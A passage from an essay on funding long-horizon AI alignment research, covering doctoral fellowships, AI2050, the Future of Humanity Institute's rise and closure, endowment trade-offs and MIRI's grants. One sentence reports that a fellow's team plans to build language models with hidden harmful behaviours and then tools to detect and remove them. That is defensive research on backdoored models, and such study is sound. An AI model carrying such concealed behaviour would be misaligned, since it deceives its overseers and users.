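Many fellows got less than five years of support. In 2020, funding ended with the fifth year of the PhD, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), so a student who won in her third year had at most three years. A year later, the fellowship offered up to five years with possible renewal (Bergal, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021). The 2022 costs also suggest awards shorter than five years. FLI paid half the cost of five of the 11 fellows, so Open Philanthropy's $1.84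 million covered the equivalent of 8.5 fellowships, at about $216,000 each. Five years of the stipend and research money would have cost $250,000 before tuition.

### The thesis and the job search stay where they were

Computer science students in the US are often funded by a supervisor's grant or by teaching. A student with a fellowship needs neither, so she can turn down a project that exists only because the supervisor's funder wants it. This helps a student who wants to pursue an unfashionable question, provided her supervisor agrees.

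Suppose Ruth had won a full five-year award at the start of her doctorate, in September. She spends the first year on courses and reading, then works on the checking problem from month 13 to month 48. Academic job applications are typically due around December of the fifth year, which is month 52. If everything goes well, she has four months to turn three years of work into papers before she applies. If the idea fails in month 30, she has less than two years to build a publication record on something else. Her supervisor would sensibly advise her to keep a safer project going alongside, so she would spend part of each week studying sycophancy again.

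A student whose award starts in her third year has 27 months before those applications are due, so she can't answer a question that takes three years. She also needs a thesis her examiners will accept. They might pass a careful account of several refuted proposals, but she would need to persuade them.

FLI has added a condition about the jobs fellows take afterward. Fellows acknowledge FLI's view that moving to a company that is racing to build AI at or above human level, without pushing for strong binding regulation, does net harm, even if they join its safety team. A fellow who takes such a job within two years of finishing promises to donate half of her gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to a charity that she and FLI agree on. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies.

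The pledge keeps FLI from paying to train staff for companies it considers dangerous, and it supports FLI's aim of a research community without financial conflicts of interest. But it makes some of the largest employers of safety researchers much less attractive. A fellow with a finished thesis and several papers can more easily do without those employers than one whose long project failed, so the pledge may slightly increase the pressure to choose a low-risk project.

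FLI's postdoctoral fellowship offers less protection than its length suggests. Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* reports that it lasts three years, subject to annual renewal based on satisfactory progress. Harvard FAS's *Future of Life Institute* adds that a mentor at the host institution must commit in writing to supporting the fellow. Annual renewal recreates the problem Manso found with one-period contracts, though this would matter less if FLI renewed almost everyone and told fellows so in advance.

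### Money for people who already have posts

AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme, supports people who are further along in their careers. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes one award for established leaders and another for postdocs and academics who don't yet have tenure. People can't apply because the nomination process is closed. Each fellowship funds a three-year project, so AI2050 is closer to a generous project grant than to HHMI's support for a person.

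The awards have become longer but provide less money per year. Schmidt Sciences (2024) announced up to $12 million over two years for 25 fellows, an average of $240,000 a year each. Schmidt Sciences (2025) offered 28 fellows more than $18 million over three years, or about $214,000 a year each. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reported a total of up to $16 million for another 28 fellows, or $190,000 a year each. These averages combine two awards of different sizes, and a Schmidt Futures notice put the early-career award at no more than $300,000 over two years. Fellows can also apply for extra money for computing and joint projects.

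Of the 21 early-career fellows named in 2025, 18 were assistant professors or about to become one. Universities pay their salaries, so the award pays for students, equipment and time. It doesn't change the date of the tenure decision, which for most new professors comes after the three-year award ends. If fellows respond to extra time as the professors in Myers and Tham's survey did, the third year should make the most difference to the senior fellows, who numbered six in 2026.

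Schmidt Sciences says it looks for ambitious work that is hard to fund elsewhere. Two projects in the 2025 class, an AI chemist and a new approach to designing language models, fit that description less well because they interest companies with far larger budgets. The class also included Dawn Song's plan to have AI write software along with proofs that the software is secure. Kohlhaas describes a 2026 project by Andrea Bajcsy on steering robots that behave unpredictably once they leave the laboratory. AI2050 covers much more than safety, so its total budget overstates what it spends on alignment.

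Eric and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million to AI2050 over five years from 2022, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), an announcement by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The 2026 class of fellows is the fifth, so later classes may need a new commitment.

### Two years to choose a problem

The Research Scholars Programme paid people a salary before they had settled on a research question. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a now-closed research institute at Oxford University, hired them for two years to think about what it called macrostrategy, or which decisions made now could matter most in the distant future. AI was one of several topics. Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* describes the intended scholar as someone considering a PhD or postdoctoral post who has many ideas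 and doesn't know which to pursue. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the programme's director, said that very few of FHI's own academics had come to their current work directly. He himself had moved from pure mathematics to questions about moral uncertainty.

About 400 people applied for the 19 places in the first two cohorts of the Research Scholars Programme. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* (2020) records two grants totalling about £1.3 million to hire more scholars.

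Scholars in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* held two-year posts and worked in six-week project cycles, with a quarterly review and a larger project in the second year. A scholar who spent one cycle on a bad idea lost six weeks of the two years, whereas Ruth's two months of failed formulations used up most of the time she had for exploring. The institute hoped that scholars would leave better able to work out what was worth doing, and it counted grant-making and community-building as good outcomes alongside research.

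A two-year programme of this kind is a good place to abandon wrong ideas early, but it is too short for the long project a scholar might choose at the end. She would still need a doctorate, a grant or an employer to fund the next several years.

### One researcher and one question

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies how people could safely use an AI system that worked like the human brain. In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he says he has studied AI safety since 2019, first in his free time, then on a grant, and now at the Astera Institute, a non-profit. He joined Astera in about 2022, and his forum profile, *Steven Byrnes*, still described him as a research fellow there in late 2025.

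Astera doesn't seem to have published the terms of the post, so it is unclear when his funding comes up for review or what he would have to show. His published work has stayed on the same subject. He wrote an introductory series on brain-like AI and later revised it. According to a summary posted with *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the revision gives higher priority to designing reward functions, the rules that define which outcomes count as good for a learning system. This adds to his earlier work on how the brain produces social instincts.

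Byrnes's work assumes that powerful AI may resemble the brain more than today's language models do. A panel that wanted measurable progress on current systems every year might well have been reluctant to renew his funding. But he chose his subject before anyone paid him to work on it, so Astera wasn't responsible for that choice. It more likely gave him more time for research. If he had about ten hours a week alongside another job, a full-time post would have roughly quadrupled that.

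Byrnes had already shown that he would work on the problem by doing so at his own expense. Other funders could choose people in the same way, although this favours those who can afford to do unpaid research. Funders can't judge from one case how often this would succeed, because people who held similar posts and produced little would be much harder to find.

### Where the fellows went

Several doctoral fellows have stayed in safety-related research. Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2022. He went on to co-found and run FAR.AI and won an AI2050 award in 2025. His team plans to build models with hidden harmful behaviours, then develop tools to find and remove those behaviours. Maksym Andriushchenko, from the same class of fellows, now leads a research group in Tübingen and won an AI2050 award in 2026, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI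 researchers. Zhijing Jin, who held both doctoral fellowships, is an assistant professor in Toronto.

These fellows are easy to trace partly because they did well. Their careers also show how one award can help a fellow win the next, which makes it harder to tell what any single award achieved.

FLI's list of results contains 15 papers, 11 of them from Jin's laboratory. Judging by their titles, most study how existing language models behave, and one of the others is a survey of alignment research. The list gives no evidence that the fellowship protects long projects, and only weak evidence that it doesn't, since a thesis on a hard theoretical question might produce nothing to list for years.

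AI2050's results are mostly counts and honours too. Schmidt Sciences reported that in one year its fellows published more than 100 papers and posters in leading venues and started 17 collaborations. It has also interviewed fellows for its *Community Perspective*, including Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. He explains how one AI model can search another's internal representations for pairs of examples that the second model wrongly treats as alike, and suggest patterns for researchers to check. He has since co-founded Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools of this kind. The published interview includes no question about whether he would have done the work without the award.

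*Next steps for departing research scholars*, from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gives the plans of eight of the first ten people to leave its Research Scholars Programme. The plans include an analyst's job at a centre for emerging technology, a postdoctoral post in AI ethics and a leading role in FHI's biotechnology team. In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, about 11 of the 19 scholars describe their experience. The project manager who collected the answers left out some questions and warned that the sample was probably unrepresentative.

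Even the question of who stayed in safety depends on which jobs count as safety work. If a Buterin fellow joined Anthropic's alignment team, a programme that counts alignment jobs would record a success, while FLI would consider the move harmful. A funder should decide which jobs qualify before it counts who stayed.

### The applicants who just missed

Funders chose these fellows because they were already good at research. The 2019 class included two students who had won best paper awards at a leading machine learning conference the year before. Bergal's call also welcomed students who already had funding, for whom the award would mainly add a community and some independence rather than a livelihood. FLI, by contrast, reserves its fellowship for people starting a PhD in the field and for existing students who couldn't otherwise fund such work. The second condition makes the money more likely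 to make a difference.

You can't tell from an alumni list how many fellows would have stayed in AI safety without the award. Suppose, hypothetically, that 32 of 40 former fellows still work on safety ten years later. The fellowship added two people to the field if 30 of them would have done so anyway, but 16 people if only 16 would have.

Better tracking of fellows would help funders estimate a fellowship's effect, but they would also need to know what happened to similar people who didn't get the award. The Royal Society's *Career pathway tracker* (2025) is part of a project that follows up on the society's early-career fellows about every five years, which is more than AI safety funders seem to do. Organisers published a *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, a six-week programme, but no comparable review of the two-year programme seems to exist.

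The unfunded researchers most similar to a funder's fellows are usually the applicants it almost chose. If a funder ranks its finalists and has ten places, the person ranked tenth is probably much like the person ranked eleventh. Comparing people just above and just below the cutoff removes most of the advantage that fellows had from the start. The summer programme interviewed about 50 people for 27 places, so its organisers could compare participants with roughly 23 other interviewees.

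The method works only if the cutoff between fellows and rejected candidates is somewhat arbitrary. AI2050 generally reserves 15 early-career awards but adds more when the candidates are unusually strong, and Open Philanthropy's classes shrank from ten to four while the number of applicants rose slightly. If a funder adds places for strong candidates, the best rejected candidate may be clearly weaker than the last fellow chosen. For the method to work, the funder would need to fix the number of places in advance, or at least save its rankings and the reasons for each decision.

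Small classes are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that five years later, 60% of the fellows just above the cutoff are working on a long-horizon question, compared with 40% of the applicants just below it. Even with an effect that large, a funder that compared five people on each side every year would need nearly 20 years of classes to have a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. Four funders could do it with five years of classes if they asked the same questions and pooled their records.

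Some rejected applicants will find other money, so comparing them with fellows would measure what the fellowship added to the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know. Application forms can also help, because they record what each person planned to study before the decision. FLI, which is already reassessing its programme, could ask both groups what became of those plans, and whether those who dropped them did so because the idea failed or because they needed to publish a paper.

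## What do endowments and ten-year grants protect, and what do they leave exposed?

The Research Scholars Programme ended with its host, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Less than six years earlier, FHI had received the largest donation in the history of its faculty. An institute can lose its researchers while it still has money to pay them, so donors who want to protect long-term research also need to consider threats other than a lack of money.

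An institute with an endowment never has to ask a funder for renewal, but an endowment takes a great deal of capital.

### What $75 million buys

Suppose an institute employs ten researchers at $300,000 a year each, including overheads. It needs $3 million a year, which requires an endowment of $75 million if it spends 4% of its capital annually. The 4% is a guess that investments will return 7% a year on average while prices rise by 3%, which would let the remaining capital keep up with inflation.

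The same $75 million would pay for 50 researchers if spread evenly over five years, or slightly more counting the return on the unspent money. The table assumes a return of 4% above inflation.

| Plan | Researchers employed | Researcher-years paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything in 5 years | 56 | 280 |
| Spend everything in 10 years | 31 | 310 |
| Spend everything in 20 years | 18 | 370 |
| Preserve the capital | 10 | 10 a year, without end |

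The endowed institute takes 28 years to fund as much research as the five-year plan, but it is the only plan that can offer a permanent post. Under the five-year plan, a researcher who arrives in year four with a three-year question will run out of time.

Endowments can also shrink. If investments fall by a fifth, 4% of the remaining $60 million pays for eight researchers instead of ten. Paying out 4% of the average value over three years would leave enough for nine in the first year. Over time, salaries may also grow faster than the fund. If the capital grows by 3% a year and researchers' pay by 6%, the institute can afford only seven or eight people after ten years. That could easily happen because AI companies are bidding for the same staff.

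### The Cooperative AI Foundation's $15 million

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) funds research on how advanced AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other. In 2021, it announced that the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, had committed $15 million to it. CAIF's website now attributes the money to Macroscopic Ventures, apparently a later name for the same funder.

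Idealist's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a profile on a website for non-profit organisations, calls this gift an "initial endowment", and EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* says that the foundation plans to use "this endowment" to make grants. But on its own website, the foundation calls the money a "philanthropic commitment", which is a promise to pay and doesn't imply that anyone will preserve the capital.

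At a 4% payout, the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) $15 million yields $600,000 a year. Its *Announcements* include a first major grant of $500,000, to a game theory laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and a second of $200,000. Together these exceed a year's payout, even before staff costs. CAIF therefore seems to be spending down the fund rather than preserving it, but grants can run for several years, and only its accounts could show whether it is.

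CAIF also doesn't rely on its founding gift alone. The Center on Emerging Risk Research gave the Carnegie Mellon laboratory another $3 million directly, and CAIF has since launched a research fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). CAIF can reach many more researchers this way, but only while its partners stay interested.

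It makes little difference to researchers whether CAIF preserves its capital, because an endowed foundation can keep making short grants indefinitely. One CAIF grant gives a Harvard project $213,707 for 2024 to 2027, so its staff face much the same funding deadlines as people supported by any other funder.

### Ten years from the Leverhulme Trust

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the opportunities and dangers of AI. Its founding grant was about the same size as CAIF's gift but had a fixed term. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced just over $15 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for a ten-year centre. Cambridge would lead it, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

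Over ten years that is $1.5 million a year, enough for five researchers at the cost assumed above. As an endowment it would have supported two. Ten years is also long enough for three three-year projects in a row. But the grant protects new arrivals less as its end approaches. Unless the centre finds other money, a postdoc with a three-year project has to arrive by the end of year seven, and a doctoral student who needs four years by the end of year six.

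The centre opened in 2016, so its ten-year grant is ending now. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) still lists the centre and its members, including early-career fellows, and describes it as funded by the Leverhulme grant. The centre therefore seems to have lasted its full term, but it is unclear who will pay its staff next.

The Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant did not commit Oxford to keeping a partner institute open for the full term. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) named the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as part of the collaboration, and its director, Nick Bostrom, was to lead the work at Oxford. The university closed FHI in 2024, with about two years of the term left.

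### The rise of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. FHI studied large questions about humanity's future, including how our species might go extinct. In its closure statement, FHI says it tried to shield researchers "from ordinary academic pressures". According to the journalist Tom Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), staff did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in the usual places decreased over time.

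At first, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had little protection from short-term pressures. The fullest insider account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there almost from the beginning. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. They felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, or about two a month. One early project, funded by the EU, was on the ethics of improving human abilities. The team produced what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions it cared about most. Ruth would have to treat her sycophancy study the same way.

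Even this partial protection let one long project change direction. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to human existence. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. Meanwhile, FHI moved away from human enhancement because it judged other topics more important. It hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. A grant for a specified project would have made both changes harder.

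Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford. Amlin, a reinsurance company, provided another 20% in return for research on errors in the insurance industry's risk models. Sandberg considers that work useful but not a natural fit.

Larger gifts followed the book's success. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records £1.6 million, mainly to build up reserves and hire staff. The next year, Open Philanthropy offered up to £13.4 million over three years, as recorded in *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. According to Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), £6 million of this was committed up front and the rest was for recruiting staff. At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff.

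That gift was far too small to endow FHI at that size. If each of the 40 cost £100,000 a year, FHI would have needed a £100 million endowment, more than the £70 million or so that Martin gave to the whole university in 2005.

### How it closed

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI at Oxford, froze hiring and fundraising. Sandberg says that much of the 2018 gift was never spent, first because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then because of the freeze. Some of the gift depended on successful hiring, so the freeze also kept FHI from receiving money its funder was willing to give. By its last update, in January 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million, roughly 70% of the maximum.

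Open Philanthropy remained interested in FHI and recommended another $3.1 million in 2021 for its early-career researchers. On another occasion it gave $400,000 for administration through a charity outside the university. An anonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum put FHI's bank balance in 2020 at about £10 million. That figure is uncertain because the only evidence the commenter cites is Sandberg's statement that much of the gift remained unspent.

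The administrative trouble affected work even when money was available. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, an administrator had to read and write 308 emails before FHI could use it. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave, wanted to expand it to cover the whole world, but the expansion never happened. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the fullest outside account of the institute, reports that a philanthropic funder offered the money, but the bureaucracy made it too difficult for the university to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

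In 2021 FHI's largest team, which studied how to govern AI, left to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty without Cotton-Barratt's involvement, and Bostrom says it set FHI back by about a year. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level.

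In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The email contained a racial slur and a racist claim about the intelligence of black people. He apologised and repudiated it, though some of his staff disliked the apology. The university suspended him during an investigation, and FHI lost contact with its director for months. In August the university told him that it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

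Senior staff considered handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. None of these plans worked, partly because staff valued their connection to Oxford. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned that it was closing in March 2024, from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

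### The university's side

Oxford has said little in public. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's important contribution to its field. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had not influenced the decision. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. FHI staff told Ough that relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined an interview.

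Sandberg also says that the faculty couldn't cope with the administration FHI needed, but the two sides disagree about who was responsible. FHI had become larger than its host and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments. In one case, FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the bill.

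Former staff also blame the institute. In a forum discussion of Sandberg's report, opened by Pablo (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that Bostrom's poor management of the relationship with the faculty would prove the biggest single cause of the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh had dealt with the faculty for four years but left well before the freeze, so he is a better witness to how the trouble started than to how it ended. Another former administrator, Carrick Flynn, wrote there that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Sandberg admits that the institute invested too little in university politics and failed to build a proper management structure as it grew.

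The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied long-term questions and belonged to the same faculty, is a rough comparison. It was still running when Ough wrote in November 2024, and he describes it as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that the faculty could tolerate such an institute, but it doesn't show whether FHI closed because of its conduct or its kind of research. In a eulogy for FHI, Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked there for many years, called its closure "overdetermined".

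### Who can stop the work

More money would not have saved FHI. Even if Open Philanthropy had given the university an endowment for the institute, the faculty could still have refused to hire, and the endowment would have kept growing with nobody to fund.

| What goes wrong | Endowed institute that employs its own staff | Endowed institute inside a university | Ten-year grant to a university |
|---|---|---|---|
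| The donor loses interest | No effect | No effect | No effect until the grant ends |
| The university freezes hiring | No effect | Staff leave while the money goes unspent | The same, while the ten years keep passing |
| Investments fall by a fifth | Two posts in ten at risk | Two posts in ten at risk | Little effect |
| AI companies raise salaries | Fewer posts, or weaker candidates | The same, with university pay scales as a further limit | The same, with university pay scales as a further limit |

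An independent organisation has to run its own payroll and find offices, and a new one lacks a university's name. FHI's staff thought Oxford's name was worth staying for, but Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI did leave and, by Sandberg's account, has been very successful, but it was FHI's largest team and may have been better placed than most to survive alone.

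A donor who prefers a university can negotiate terms before paying. The agreement could give the institute the right to make its own appointments within the university's employment rules, and let the donor move unspent money elsewhere if hiring stopped for more than, say, six months. After paying, a donor has less influence. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

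### Should a donor pay for permanence?

Independence from funders matters more in alignment than in most sciences because alignment has so few funders. An endowed institute can continue a line of research after its donor has moved on. It can also commit to later periods regardless of early results, as Manso's exploration contract requires. Funders with annual budgets can't easily do this.

But the institute has to pass that security on to its researchers. FHI hired people for two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that perhaps 30% were offered an extension. Ruth's question needs three years, so on a two-year contract she would probably have had to leave before answering it. Sandberg defends short contracts because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and they let FHI take a chance on unusual people. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue much the same about Chicago's doctoral students.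 In the forum discussion, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts keep out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who won't give up a permanent post for a temporary one. An endowed institute could take chances on people and still offer some of them security by starting them on three-year contracts and making some of them permanent.

The main objection to an endowment is that it leaves most of the money unspent. In its first year, the institute in the example spends $3 million on research and keeps $72 million in investments. If the important work has to happen within ten years, 31 researchers will get more done than 10. A donor might reply that there may not be 31 suitable people to hire. If there are only 15, spending faster means hiring weaker candidates or leaving money unspent, as FHI had to do for other reasons. Everyone hired under the faster plan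 would also need a new job at the same time, when the money ran out.

A 20-year spend-down avoids much of this problem. It pays for almost twice as many researchers as a permanent endowment, and anyone who joins in the first ten years has at least ten years of funding ahead. It also limits how long an institution can outlive its purpose. Sandberg mentions a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years and start again only if people still need it. He is sad that FHI closed after 19 years but glad that it never became "pointlessly self-perpetuating".

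An institute that doesn't need to raise money may never be told when it is wrong. Sandberg thinks the people at FHI may have shared a picture of the future that needed more constant challenge, even though FHI always had funders to satisfy. An endowed group would have even less reason to listen to critics. Outside reviews every few years, like those HHMI uses for its investigators, could help if the reviewers can end a research programme rather than only comment on it.

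The choice of reviewers matters as much as their powers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The faculty was a powerful check on the institute, but it acted through hiring rules and delays. Nobody had to say which of FHI's ideas were bad, so its researchers learned nothing about their work from losing their jobs.

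## What came of patient funding for alignment theory?

The Future of Humanity Institute had money that its university wouldn't let it spend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wasn't part of a university, and it did its own hiring and chose its own research problems. By 2020, more than half its budget came from a funder that had publicly expressed doubts about its research.

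### Betting on likely failures

That funder was Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 published an essay on "hits-based giving" by Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director. He argued that a philanthropist should compare grants by expected value, which means weighting the good each outcome would do by its probability. A $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths is then worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if a success would be large enough.

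Karnofsky cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for research on crops in poor countries that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. One such success could make up for many failures. He acknowledged some survivorship bias in his examples, since he didn't know how many similar projects had failed, but noted that he hadn't picked them from a huge number of cases. He also thought philanthropists were well placed to take these risks because they don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide public.

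A funder should therefore give up some habits that are sensible elsewhere, such as asking for strong evidence first, deferring to experts, or expecting to justify every grant fully in writing, because any of these could rule out the biggest successes. Karnofsky instead wanted staff to understand a field deeply, or to trust someone who did, and to ask how much good a project would do if everything went right.

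Manso's model concerns the risks a researcher will take, whereas hits-based giving concerns how many failures a funder should expect and leaves open how to treat a researcher whose project has failed. Hits-based giving also works best with many bets. If each project has a 10% chance of success, a funder with 20 projects has a 12% chance of no successes, but a funder with five has a 59% chance. Alignment theory has had only a handful of groups to fund, so a sound policy could easily produce nothing for years. A later forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed studying how often such grants succeed.

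### A grant against the reviewers' doubts

MIRI had concentrated since 2013 on a programme called Agent Foundations, which it set out in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). The programme used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should think when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. A chess program can treat the board as separate from itself, but a very capable AI system would be a small part of the world it was trying to predict, and would sometimes have to reason about itself. One result, logical induction, is a way to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

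In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of this mathematics as "deconfusion". MIRI didn't expect the work to provide a design for a safe AI system. Soares gave infinity as an example. At ten he had talked nonsense about it, as had the best mathematicians of 1700, but by 20 he could think clearly about it because later mathematicians had worked out the right concepts. He thought that people were similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

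In 2016 Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of MIRI's research programme. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, and four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed them, though one was still confidential and got only internal reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

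The advisers judged the work difficult but, with one exception, unimpressive. The output was about what they would expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has driven AI progress ever since, which makes that doubt look more justified.

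MIRI had predicted in writing that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had too little time for discussion. If that was right, the review was a weak test. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if the progress was real and 95% of the time if it wasn't. An unfavourable review would then lower a funder's estimate of the chance of real progress from 50% to about 46%, while a favourable one would raise it to 80%.

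Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 instead. Its staff were unsure of their judgement of the research, since few people were qualified to assess it and MIRI had studied the problem for years when hardly anyone else did. They also wanted more variety in the field and thought MIRI's research might improve. Part of the grant was meant to acknowledge MIRI's early work and the time its staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy warned that it was unlikely to still be renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

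The case for funding grew stronger within about a year, when a respected machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy renewed its support at a much higher level, though its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance.

| Year | Grant | Period | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Renewal likely after a year | Uncertainty about its own doubts, variety, past contributions |
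| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | One very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Case much as before, with a committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | Case much as before, with a committee setting the amount |

These grants come to about $14.6 million. All were general support, a form of core funding, so MIRI could move the money between projects. MIRI (2020) estimated that Open Philanthropy would provide $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, about 60% of MIRI's expected budget. The 2017 grant had averaged $1.25 million a year. Yet Open Philanthropy's short notes on the 2019 and 2020 grants contain no new evidence about the research. The 2017 review was a good reason for patience, but less clearly a reason to more than triple the yearly support.

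### A private attempt to replace deep learning

By then MIRI was spending much of its effort on work other than what the reviewers had read. In 2017 it announced that it would explore new research directions alongside Agent Foundations. Engineers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, adjusting millions or billions of numbers a little at a time until the system's answers improve. The resulting system works, but the engineers don't know in detail how. MIRI wanted to develop a different basis for powerful AI whose workings people could understand from the start.

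Soares described two further aims, to find parts of thinking that people could make fully transparent and to test some of the harder alignment problems in software. Progress on Agent Foundations had depended on a rare kind of mathematician, but he believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. He admitted that most outsiders would see no practical use in it and that the new methods wouldn't sort pictures of cats any time soon. Still, he wrote in November 2018, "None of us expect this research to die soon."

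In the same post, Soares explained that MIRI would now keep most results private unless it decided to release them. He feared that a real understanding of how to build controllable AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. He also thought explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people.

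Privacy sheltered MIRI's researchers from outside judgement more completely than a long grant could. But Soares wrote that it would also make recruiting harder, bring MIRI less criticism from other scientists, and leave prospective donors less able to tell whether the work deserved support. Researchers who left would also have little to show their next employer, as would those leaving ARIA's secure non-profit.

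### The statement of December 2020

In December 2019 MIRI told its supporters that it was making steady progress but that the concrete results so far were disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

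Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because he thought the field had to succeed before AI became as capable as people, so even a promising approach was worth giving up if it moved too slowly. Some staff left because the new plans didn't suit their skills, while others tried to rescue parts of the work or looked for something new. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year across all its programmes, and it chose not to hold a formal winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans.

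MIRI's public theory work had continued on a smaller scale. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. ARIA later funded Kosoy's work on her theories. Scott Garrabrant had published a new mathematical description of agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* announced a major new result from him, Finite Factored Sets, about how to infer the order of events in time from patterns in probabilities.

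### Money that outlasted the research

MIRI received its largest gift to date five months after admitting failure. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million more, with no schedule for spending it.

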